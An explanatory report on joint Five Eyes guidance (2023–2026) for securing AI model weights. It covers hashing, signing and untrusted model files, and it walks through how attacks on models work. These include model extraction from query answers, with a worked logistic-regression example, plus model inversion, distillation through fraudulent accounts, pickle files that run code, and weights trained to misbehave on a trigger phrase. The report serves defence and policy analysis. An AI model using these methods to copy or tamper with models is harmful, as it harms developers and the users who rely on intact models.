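# Joint Five Eyes security guidance on AI model weights, 2023 to 2026

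## Model weights, the agencies and the status of their advice

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Between November 2023 and May 2025, the cyber security agencies of these countries, sometimes with agencies of other states, published three main documents on securing AI systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led work on the first, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the 2023 guidelines), which covers a system's whole life, from design to maintenance. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led the other two. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (the 2024 deployment sheet) is for organisations that run AI systems built by others, and *AI Data Security* (the 2025 data sheet) covers the data used to train and operate a system.

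A model's weights are a file that a thief can copy like any other, and they are most of what a developer gets for the money it spends on training.

### What weights are and why a copy is enough

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its architecture determines which operations happen and in what order, and its weights are the numbers used in them. In a large language model, software cuts the input text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by one large table of weights after another, with some simpler steps in between. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

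Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that followed in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. After training, the weights contain whatever the model has learned. This is why NSA and its partners, who define weights as the "learnable parameters" of a deep neural network, can also call them the "essence" of an AI system.

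To run the model, a person needs the weights, a program that implements the architecture, and chips with enough memory, but not the training data, the developer's computing cluster or the developer's consent. In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA say cautiously that attackers who acquire the weights may be able to reconstruct what the model does, or the data behind it. That caution seems misplaced for the model's function, since somebody who has both the weights and the architecture has nothing left to reconstruct. It better fits the training data, which an attacker would have to infer, and the indirect route the agencies mention in the same passage, in which an attacker sends queries to the model without obtaining the weights. Rebuilding a model from its answers, known as model extraction, generally produces only an imitation of the model that an attacker would get by copying the weight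 file without authorisation (exfiltration).

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can train the model further for purposes the developer would not allow. The developer's usual controls, such as request filters, logs of user queries and account closures, operate on its own servers and do not apply to a copy run elsewhere.

How large is that file? One multiplies the number of weights by the number of bytes each takes up. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes, and can often round it to 8 bits, or 1 byte, without much loss of quality. For two round cases:

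- 70 billion weights × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB
- 1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 trillion bytes, or 1 TB

Either file fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, 140 GB take about 19 minutes to send and 1 TB about two and a quarter hours. A thief who used only a hundredth of that speed to avoid standing out in the network traffic would need about 31 hours for the smaller file and a little over nine days for the larger. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) mostly do not disclose their weight counts, so the figure of a trillion weights is only an illustration, but it gives the order of magnitude. A careless transfer of a file this large may trigger an alarm, but its size alone is not a reliable protection against theft.

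### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists try to protect three properties of data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation, and availability means that the data are there when their owner needs them. In the 2024 deployment sheet, NSA and its partners give improving these properties in AI systems as their first goal. In the 2025 data sheet, NSA adopts a definition of data security from a US intelligence community lexicon. That definition covers the same three properties as protection from unauthorised discovery, access and use (confidentiality), from modification (integrity) and from destruction (availability).

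For a weight file, a loss of confidentiality is the hardest to repair. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An owner who does notice has no remedy comparable to changing a stolen password, because the copy still works and whoever has it can make more. A commercial service also has to keep its weights in the memory of every group of machines that answers users, so they exist in many places at once.

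Integrity fails when someone changes the weight file. Random damage would probably just make the model noticeably worse. A deliberate change is more dangerous, because an attacker can train a model to behave normally except when a particular phrase appears in the input. Some file formats can also contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the weights. NCSC and CISA therefore tell organisations to treat imported models and weight files as untrusted third-party code, and to scan and isolate them.

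The standard check on integrity is a cryptographic hash. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, or hash, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. The developer shares the hash, and each recipient recomputes it from their copy of the file and compares the two. An attacker who can replace both the file and the shared hash can defeat this check, so developers can add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA advise developers to hash or sign weight files as soon as the model has finished training. The timing matters because a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer computed the hash. It can't reveal earlier tampering, such as corrupted training data.

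Availability is the more ordinary problem. An intruder may delete the weights or encrypt them for ransom, or a storage system may fail. A developer without a backup may then have to pay for the training again. But every backup is another copy that could be stolen, so measures that protect availability can weaken confidentiality. NSA and its partners therefore advise organisations to encrypt archived copies and store the keys separately.

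### Closed and open weights

How much each property matters depends on whether the developer has published the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on machines it controls and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online for anyone to download.

Published weights have no confidentiality to protect, because anyone can download them. Their integrity still needs protection, and may need more care than that of unpublished weights, because a public file passes through repositories and re-uploads where someone can replace it with a tampered version. The 2024 deployment sheet from NSA and its partners advises organisations not to run models right away in the enterprise environment, and to inspect imported models in a separate secure zone. Availability is usually easy to restore by downloading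 the file again, as long as someone still hosts it.

If a bank continues training a public model on its own records, it produces new weights that nobody else has and that may contain traces of those records. The new weights are confidential even though the original weights are not. NSA and its partners do not distinguish between open and closed weights in their advice on protecting them, so each deployer has to decide which of the recommended protections are useful for the weights it holds.

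### The agencies

In four of the five countries, the national cyber security centre is part of the agency that collects foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals).

- In the United Kingdom, NCSC is part of GCHQ. It advises government, business and the public, and takes reports of significant incidents.
- Australia's equivalent is the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), hence the usual name "ASD's ACSC".
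- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does this work within Canada's Communications Security Establishment.
- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) sits in the Government Communications Security Bureau.

The United States divides the job among three bodies. CISA, an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect the networks of civilian federal departments and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime and foreign espionage. American organisations can report a break-in to either agency, and the contact page of the 2024 deployment sheet lists both. NSA combines signals intelligence with cyber security. Its defensive work centres on National Security Systems (the government's military, intelligence and classified networks) and on the companies that supply the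 armed forces. NSA (2024) named these two groups as the intended readers when it released the deployment sheet, but said the advice applies to anyone who brings AI into a managed environment.

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which NSA set up in September 2023, handles the agency's work on AI. Press coverage quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center* says the centre followed an NSA study that had identified securing AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, said the centre would work with industry, national laboratories, universities and "select foreign partners". The 2024 deployment sheet was the centre's first publication. Congress gave the centre a basis in statute more than a year after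 NSA set it up. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires NSA's director to establish such a centre and have it develop guidance against attacks on AI.

The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new name presumably follows from President Trump's 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NSA (2026) used the new name in October, when it announced joint guidance on incidents during the training and testing of models. The centre's mandate does not seem to have changed. NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* still describes the task as protecting training data, models and their abilities from digital attacks, thefts and damage.

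### What a joint guidance document is

One or two agencies lead the drafting of a joint guidance document, others comment on it and add their names, and the partners then publish or announce it themselves. When the UK's NCSC announced the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), it wrote that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" them. New Zealand's NCSC published the guidelines a day later under the label "Joint Guidance". Companies may help with the text without signing it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the contributors to the 2023 guidelines, but contributing does not commit them to following the guidelines.

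All three documents are marked TLP:CLEAR. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that security teams use to tell recipients how far they may share information, and CLEAR means there is no restriction. Anyone can read the advice, including the intruders it is meant to keep out. This limits what the agencies can include, and they are unlikely to have published what they know about particular intruders in these documents.

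The agencies also offer the documents "as is". In the 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA add that the authoring organisations accept no liability for loss or damage from using the guidelines, except where the law requires it. NSA and its partners disclaim any warranty and describe the deployment sheet as part of their mission to issue "cybersecurity specifications and mitigations".

The three documents create no legal duty. They set no deadlines or penalties and provide for no inspections, and the agencies tell readers to adapt the advice to their own uses and to the attackers they expect. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but these documents are not such directives, which would not apply to private companies anyway. The advice becomes an obligation only if someone with the authority to impose one adopts it, such as a legislature, a regulator, or a customer who writes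 it into a contract.

Nor are the three documents equally the work of the Five Eyes, as their signatories show.

| Document | Lead | Agencies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines (November 2023) | NCSC-UK and CISA | 23, including all seven that signed the 2024 deployment sheet | 18: the Five Eyes and 13 others |
| 2024 deployment sheet (April 2024) | NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center | 7: NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | 5: exactly the Five Eyes |
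| 2025 data sheet (May 2025) | NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center | 6: NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | 4: the Five Eyes without Canada |

The 13 other countries behind the 2023 guidelines include Chile, Nigeria, France, Japan and Singapore. The 2025 data sheet does not explain why Canada is missing, and its absence alone is not enough to infer a disagreement. Of the three documents in the table, only the 2024 deployment sheet is strictly a Five Eyes document, and it is also the only one that gives the protection of model weights its own heading. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies from the five countries have since published a joint sheet on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

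## November 2023: the guidelines for secure AI system development

NCSC and CISA published the 2023 guidelines on 27 November, less than four weeks after the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The White House had already addressed model weights twice that year, in more specific terms than the agencies used.

### The commitments, the order and the summit

The NCSC had published principles for securing machine-learning systems in 2022. A later edition of its *Machine learning principles*, which refers to the 2023 guidelines, describes models and datasets as a significant investment and therefore an attractive target for theft.

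In the United States, model weights became a matter of policy on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the commitment on weights, the companies promise to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment.

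Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. They cover only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, and the White House listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one had to surpass. Read literally, the commitments do not cover the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI sold access to but had never published. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

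On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which the Federal Register published two days later. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital measures protected them. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that does well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One of the order's three examples of such tasks is enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

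The order therefore connects offensive cyber capability with the protection of weights, but indirectly. It used that capability to help define which models mattered, and required their developers to describe how they protected the weights. It set no minimum level of protection, and a later order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

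The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. In the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W wrote that the summit had stressed a "secure by design" approach, in which developers build security in from the start and take responsibility for it rather than leaving it to customers. She presented the guidelines as building on the July commitments and complementing the executive order.

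Seventeen companies, universities and institutes contributed to the guidelines. They include five of the seven companies from July: Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind listed separately), Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta are not on the list. The other contributors include the policy research organisation RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Alan Turing Institute, Palantir and Scale AI. The agencies could therefore consult people whose job is to protect frontier model weights, but the text seems to contain little of what those people know.

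### Where the guidelines touch on weights

The guidelines use the word "weights" three times in about 20 pages. NCSC and CISA warn organisations about weights they import, list acquiring weights as one way to access a model, and recommend hashes for weight files. Several other passages cover weights by implication because they concern models, assets or systems in general.

The guidelines advise providers to model threats by working out who might attack their system, how, and with what consequences. NCSC and CISA tell providers to consider that some threats may grow as AI systems become "high value targets" and as AI makes new, automated attacks possible. This advice concerns whole systems rather than weights in particular, and the only source of value the agencies name is the data a system uses. Apart from a general instruction to prevent malicious use of one's own system, the mention of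 automated attacks is the closest they come to discussing offensive AI. They say that attackers may use AI against AI systems, but they don't mention that someone might steal a model to attack other people with it.

In the development section, NCSC and CISA list models among a provider's AI-related assets, along with data, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments. They say providers should recognise where these assets "represent significant investment and where access to them enables an attacker". Providers should also know where each asset is, control its versions, secure it, and be able to return to a known good state after an attack.

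Keeping track of a model's weights is hard because there are many copies. Training software saves the current weights at regular intervals so that the developer doesn't lose the whole run in a crash, and each of these checkpoints is a usable model. Researchers also make variants, and the machines that serve users hold further copies. A developer can't protect copies it has lost track of, however good its controls on the rest. The assessments on the agencies' list also deserve care because they include information about "potentially unsafe capabilities", which would help a thief decide which model is worth stealing.

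The advice on infrastructure bears most directly on theft of the weights. NCSC and CISA ask for access controls on models, data and the pipelines that process them, in research and development as well as deployment. They also ask for environments that hold sensitive code or data to be segregated, so that a password stolen from the team that runs the company website, for example, does not open the storage system where the weights are kept. They add that these measures help against ordinary cyber attacks that aim to steal a model.

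The passage's inclusion of research is probably its most useful point for a frontier developer. A new model exists in the research environment for months before customers see it, and researchers tend to want quick access to everything. The NCSC warns in its principles that work begun in a less secure research environment can leave vulnerabilities that are hard to remove once the model becomes a product.

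### Direct and indirect access

Under the heading "Protect your model continuously", NCSC and CISA name two ways to access a model's function or its training data: directly, by acquiring the weights, or indirectly, by querying the model.

The agencies tell providers to protect "the model and data from direct and indirect access, respectively", and then list two measures. The wording is awkward, but "respectively" more plausibly pairs each route with one of those measures. Providers would use "standard cyber security best practices" against direct access, and controls on the query interface, which should detect and prevent attempts to get confidential information out, against indirect access. Read literally, the sentence would mean guarding the model only against theft of the file and the data only against queries, although the agencies have just explained that queries can reveal a model's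 function. The agencies recommend nothing more specific against direct access in this passage, which is much less help against somebody who copies the weights than the heading suggests.

The guidelines give slightly more detail on confidentiality where the data are very sensitive, and mention two privacy-enhancing technologies. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise, usually during training, so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. It limits what a thief can learn about individuals from the weights, but does not stop anyone from copying them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle, a company could run a model this way without exposing its weights, but the extra computation makes this largely impractical for a frontier model. The agencies warn that such guarantees can be difficult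 or expensive.

Besides model extraction, NCSC's principles describe indirect attacks such as model inversion, which recovers samples of the training data from a deployed model, and membership inference, which establishes only whether a particular record was in that data. Against a bank's fraud model, extraction would give an attacker a similar fraud detector, inversion would give them something resembling customers' records, and membership inference would reveal that a certain person was a customer.

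### Extraction from 2016 to the present

The agencies support their claim that attackers can reconstruct a model's function by citing a 2016 paper by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. The researchers attacked the machine-learning services of the time, where a customer uploaded data, the service trained a model, and other people could pay to query it. They trained the target models in their own accounts, then attacked them as an outsider would, using only the answers to their queries.

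Their simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Many services returned p to many decimal places. An attacker who knows x and p can turn the formula round:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

This is a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, b, so an attacker can solve for all of them with d + 1 suitable queries. For a model with two inputs, that takes three queries. Suppose the attacker sends (0, 0) and receives 0.6225, which gives b = 0.5. The query (1, 0) returns 0.9241, so the first weight plus b is 2.5 and the first weight is 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.3775, so the second weight plus b is −0.5 and the second weight is −1.

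Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy models of this kind in their experiments, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries did not depend on the amount of training data, so an attacker could copy a model that was expensive to train for the same price as any other model of its size.

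Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests on its features, required a different method. The researchers used the confidence value to identify the path an input had taken through the tree. They changed one feature at a time and noted where the path changed, which let them reconstruct the tests. Every copy in the following table matched its target on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
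|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Income data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

They also copied small neural networks. Copying one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Such an attack would not work on a modern language model. At five queries per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would take 350 billion queries, and the equations would be vastly harder to solve.

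The obvious countermeasure is to return only the answer and withhold the probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that this slowed their attack but did not stop it. For simple two-way classifiers, they built copies that agreed with the original over 99% of the time, using 827 queries on average, by focusing on inputs their current copy was least certain about. More complicated models took up to 100 times as many queries as they had with probabilities. NCSC and CISA recommend a mild version of this defence when they ask for useful outputs that do not reveal unnecessary detail.

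The paper also shows how extraction can help with inversion. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, but when they could only query it, they needed about 20,600 queries per face, which would come to around 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the inversion against the copy on their own computer, without querying the original again. The results looked the same as those from the original model. Somebody who steals the weight file can skip the extraction, so direct access also endangers the training data more than queries do.

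(The paper uses the words "direct" and "indirect" differently from the guidelines. Its direct queries go straight to the model, and its indirect queries pass through a step that first converts the input. Both count as indirect access in the agencies' sense.)

Later researchers took on larger models and mostly settled for less than the exact weights. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits work from 2020 with separating two goals an attacker may have: a copy that predicts as well as the original on normal inputs, and a copy that also matches it on inputs designed to confuse it. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that researchers in 2020 extracted versions of BERT, an early language model, that had been adapted for narrow tasks such as classification. They did this through the models' APIs, and their copies came close to the originals' performance.

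The best evidence that queries can recover weights from a commercial language model appeared a few months after the guidelines. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the last large table of weights, which converts the model's internal list of numbers into a score for each possible token. For less than 20 dollars, they recovered this table for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from transformations that the answers cannot reveal. This showed that the internal lists were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the length of the list and estimated that recovering the table would cost under 2,000 dollars. The attack extracted weights without a break-in, but it did not reveal the earlier layers, and the recovered weights were not enough to run the models.

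Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers, is a more practical way to acquire the rival's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 NSA, CISA and the FBI, three of the US agencies behind the guidelines, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses six companies of distillation and describes it as the core of their development strategy. This would have given the companies training material and a model with some of Claude's abilities, but not Claude's weights.

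The campaigns also show how hard it is to follow the agencies' advice to detect such attempts at the query interface. NCSC's principles note that attackers often stand out because they query much faster than a typical user. But 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account on average, and a busy programmer could easily have as many. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query looks plausible and that a suspicious pattern emerges only over many of them. A provider therefore has to look across accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic now searches its traffic for coordinated activity and checks the identity of high-risk customers more strictly. The guidelines call for monitoring and logging inputs, which this kind of detection requires,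 but they do not explain what to look for.

### Hashes and signatures

NCSC and CISA's instruction to hash or sign weight files after training is much more concrete. A developer could carry it out as follows.

1. When training ends, the developer hashes each weight file. The common function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Large models come in many files, so the developer makes a list of file names and hashes.
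2. Signing software combines a hash of this list with the developer's private key and produces a signature.
3. The developer distributes the files, the list and the signature. The matching public key should reach recipients by a separate channel they already trust.
4. A recipient uses the public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the list comes from the holder of the private key and nobody has changed it since.
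5. The recipient hashes each weight file and compares the result with the list. If one hash differs, the recipient should not load the model.

The procedure is as useful within a company as between companies. A server can repeat the last two steps every time it loads a model, which would detect whether an intruder had swapped the file in storage. But the procedure works only if the private key stays secret, because anyone who steals it can sign a tampered model that recipients will accept as genuine. The agencies acknowledge this risk by saying that good key management is essential.

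The guidelines mention checkpoints as an example of datasets, although a checkpoint is a saved state of the model. The advice to hash checkpoints is still sound. If a developer finds that somebody has interfered with a training run, it can return to an earlier checkpoint and use the hash to check that the file hasn't changed since it was saved.

Hashing and signing do not hinder a thief, because they leave the weight file as readable as before. A signature may even help the thief sell a copy, since the copy has the same hash as the original and a buyer can use the signature to confirm that the weights are genuine. Hashes can reveal tampering if somebody checks them before using the file, but they cannot prevent it. Keeping a thief from reading the weights requires encryption, which the agencies did not recommend for weight files until the 2024 deployment sheet.

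### Why imported weights count as untrusted code

Weights are only numbers, but loading somebody else's can be dangerous because of how some file formats work. A program saves a model by turning the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation, and loads the model by reversing this process.

For years many developers used pickle, Python's standard serialisation format. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which the loading program carries out one by one. One kind of instruction calls a function with given arguments. Normally the function does something harmless, such as creating a table of numbers, but the format also permits calls to functions that run commands on the computer. An attacker can add such an instruction to a working model. When someone loads the file, the command runs, but the model loads normally and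 the user notices nothing.

There are weak points other than pickle. The guidelines cite a public demonstration involving TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. In it, the attacker hides code in a "Lambda layer", a part of a model that can hold any function. The NCSC's principles note that attackers can also exploit the compiler that prepares a model for a particular chip.

Safetensors is a file format that the AI company Hugging Face designed to avoid the problem. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each table of weights (its name, dimensions, number type and position in the file), followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads the description and copies the numbers into memory. The file contains no instructions that an attacker could have the program execute. NCSC and CISA recommend scanning and isolation, along with a check that the software library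 has controls against untrusted models. They do not mention safetensors or name any other format as safe.

NCSC recommends tools that scan pickle files for threats, but calls scanning tools for code and data imperfect. A scanner looks for suspicious function calls, which attackers can disguise. Isolation, which the 2024 deployment sheet covers in more detail, limits the damage when a scanner misses something. Safetensors does not protect against weights that an attacker has trained to misbehave, or against malicious code in the separate architecture files that come with some models.

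Imported weights can also expose a frontier developer to theft of its own weights. Its researchers regularly download other organisations' models for comparison or experiments. If one of them loads a malicious file on a machine that can read the company's weights, the attacker's code can read them too. The warning about imported weights is therefore more useful against exfiltration than the advice on hashes, although the agencies present it as part of choosing suppliers.

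### The intended readers and the complaint that the advice is generic

NCSC and CISA address the guidelines primarily to providers who use models hosted by an organisation or who rely on external APIs. They define a provider as any body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. They also urge all stakeholders, including data scientists, developers, managers and risk owners, to read the guidelines.

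A company that builds a product on somebody else's API fits this description but never handles the weights. The advice on protecting weight files doesn't apply to this part of the main audience. Its concerns are the data it sends to the model's owner and the owner's security, which the agencies tell it to examine. A company that hosts a model has at least some weights to protect. Frontier developers are also providers, since they put their models into service under their own names, but they are not the main intended readers.

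A frontier developer could adopt two measures more or less as written, signing weight files at the end of training and keeping imported models away from anything valuable. The instructions to inventory assets and separate research environments are sound, but the agencies let the developer decide how strictly to follow them. They ask for "appropriate" access controls without saying what would be appropriate for a file that cost a fortune to produce. They do not tell developers to limit the number of copies of the weights or to watch for large outgoing transfers.

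The guidelines also don't mention insiders, which is surprising because they claim to build on the July commitments. The companies had promised in those commitments to restrict access by job and to look for insider threats. The guidelines contain less about protecting weights than these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had promised four months earlier. NCSC's own principles are also more specific, at least in the later edition, which recommends multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored data and, where necessary, two-person controls, so that no one can reach or change an asset alone.

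SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" and the "barest of outlines" of what technology managers need to do. The reviewer still found them useful as a reminder of the basics and as material for a company's own security manual. In NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, US Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas praised the guidelines as a "common sense path" and a "historic agreement", though the SiliconANGLE reviewer disagreed that the agreement was historic.

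The agencies had reasons for staying general. The guidelines cover all types of machine learning, from spam filters to frontier models, and NCSC and CISA note that attackers and their methods vary between organisations, so not all of the advice will apply to everyone. NCSC says it based its principles on a generic workflow to cover many kinds of system, and did not intend them as a checklist. Its press release on the guidelines lists small businesses and sole traders among the intended readers. A longer, stricter document would presumably also have taken the 18 countries longer to agree on.

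These are fair reasons for a general document, but they don't quite excuse the thin treatment of weights. The agencies included a paragraph on technical debt (the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later), which affects all software. They could also have included one for the few companies that train the most capable models, and several of those companies were helping with the text.

The gap could have practical consequences. *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that many state and federal laws already require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and that nobody has settled what this means for AI. Regulators may use the guidelines as a baseline, even though they are not binding. After a theft of weights, a regulator that did so could ask whether the developer had kept its research environment separate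 and followed standard practice. But it could hardly fault the developer for leaving the weights unencrypted or giving hundreds of employees access to them, because the guidelines address neither point.

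## April 2024: whom the NSA-led sheet addresses and why it singles out weights

On 15 April 2024 NSA released the 2024 deployment sheet, the first publication of its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The sheet contains considerably more about weights than the 2023 guidelines do, but most of its 11 pages concern ordinary network security. The heading "Protect model weights" covers three bullet points, and weights also come up in the advice on access and encryption. Kelley (2024), in *Five Eyes agencies issue guidance on securing AI*, overstates this a little in describing "a particular focus on protecting AI model weights". In their conclusion, however, the agencies single out weights as a "particularly critical" component and give reasons, which the 2023 guidelines never did for weights specifically.

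### What the sheet took from earlier guidance

NSA and its partners expanded the 2023 guidelines' sections on deployment and on operation and maintenance, but not those on design and development. They cite the guidelines for their advice on hashing each model release, tracking changes to code and models, checking suppliers and securing APIs. Most of the advice on weights comes from other sources. For access rules, encryption and isolation, the agencies cite the general security goals that CISA recommends to every sector, and for isolation they also cite a Canadian standard on dividing networks into zones. They seem to have applied established rules for sensitive files to model weights.

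The sheet's other main source is *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) published in January. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), 14 other agencies from 10 countries were co-publishers. The countries are the rest of the Five Eyes plus Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden. The guidance is for organisations that use AI, whether they host the system themselves or rely on somebody else's, and it refers developers to the 2023 guidelines. Its web version is labelled as being for businesses of every size and for government, while the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024) mentions only medium businesses to large organisations.

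The Australian-led guidance has a section on model theft that covers extraction, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls a "model stealing attack". In its example, an insurance company uses a model to produce quotes for customers, and a competitor who queries the model often enough can build a similar one without sharing the cost of developing the original. The agencies call this a serious intellectual property concern, but they do not discuss any harm a thief might do with the model beyond competing with its owner.

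The Australian-led guidance mentions theft of the weights only in passing. The agencies say that multi-factor authentication and tight limits on privileged accounts reduce the risk of "model theft", and they advise organisations to watch the network and the machines that host a model for attempts to copy system data. In a passage on suppliers, they call the security of the training data and "model parameters" critical, but don't explain how to secure the parameters. NSA and its partners cite the guidance for only two specific measures: phishing-resistant authentication, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake login page, and backups that nobody can alter, which protect availability rather than confidentiality.

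### The audience

NSA and its partners say their advice is most applicable to organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud (cloud infrastructure reserved for one organisation). This report calls these organisations deployers. The advice is especially applicable to deployers in "high-threat, high-value environments". The agencies do not define that phrase, but it presumably means places where capable attackers are active and the assets are worth their effort. The advice does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. For design and development, the agencies refer readers to the 2023 guidelines.

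An organisation that rents ordinary public cloud servers to run a model is outside the main description but not among the exclusions, and the agencies include advice for cloud deployments.

NSA's announcement names owners of National Security Systems and defence contractors first, then extends the advice to others. CISA's announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, mentions neither group and encourages all organisations that run externally developed systems to apply the guidance. The difference follows from the agencies' jobs. According to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), Nakasone wanted the centre to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry, and NSA still gives that as the centre's purpose.

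Read literally, the description includes cloud companies that host other firms' frontier models for their own customers, though the agencies may not have had them in mind. Such a company runs the model itself rather than passing queries on to the developer, so it operates an externally developed system on infrastructure it controls. It would be a deployer holding some of the most valuable weights in the world. The sheet does not address the particular problems of such a company, which has to let thousands of strangers use the model while keeping the weights away from them.

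### The reasons for protecting weights

NSA and its partners say that weights "uniquely represent" the result of several costly and difficult prerequisites for training an advanced model, including computing resources, training data and algorithmic optimisations. In the closing summary, they add that organisations should limit and protect access to the weights because they are the "essence of the AI system".

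The argument is strongest for computing power. A developer pays for a training run once, and anyone who copies the resulting weights avoids that cost entirely. The owner still has a working model after the theft, but no longer has exclusive use of it.

Stealing a model's weights also saves a thief the cost of collecting and processing the training data. The agencies describe that data as "potentially sensitive", so theft could disclose it. Disclosure is the only stated concern that isn't financial. A model trained on cheap but secret records would need protection even if the training itself cost almost nothing.

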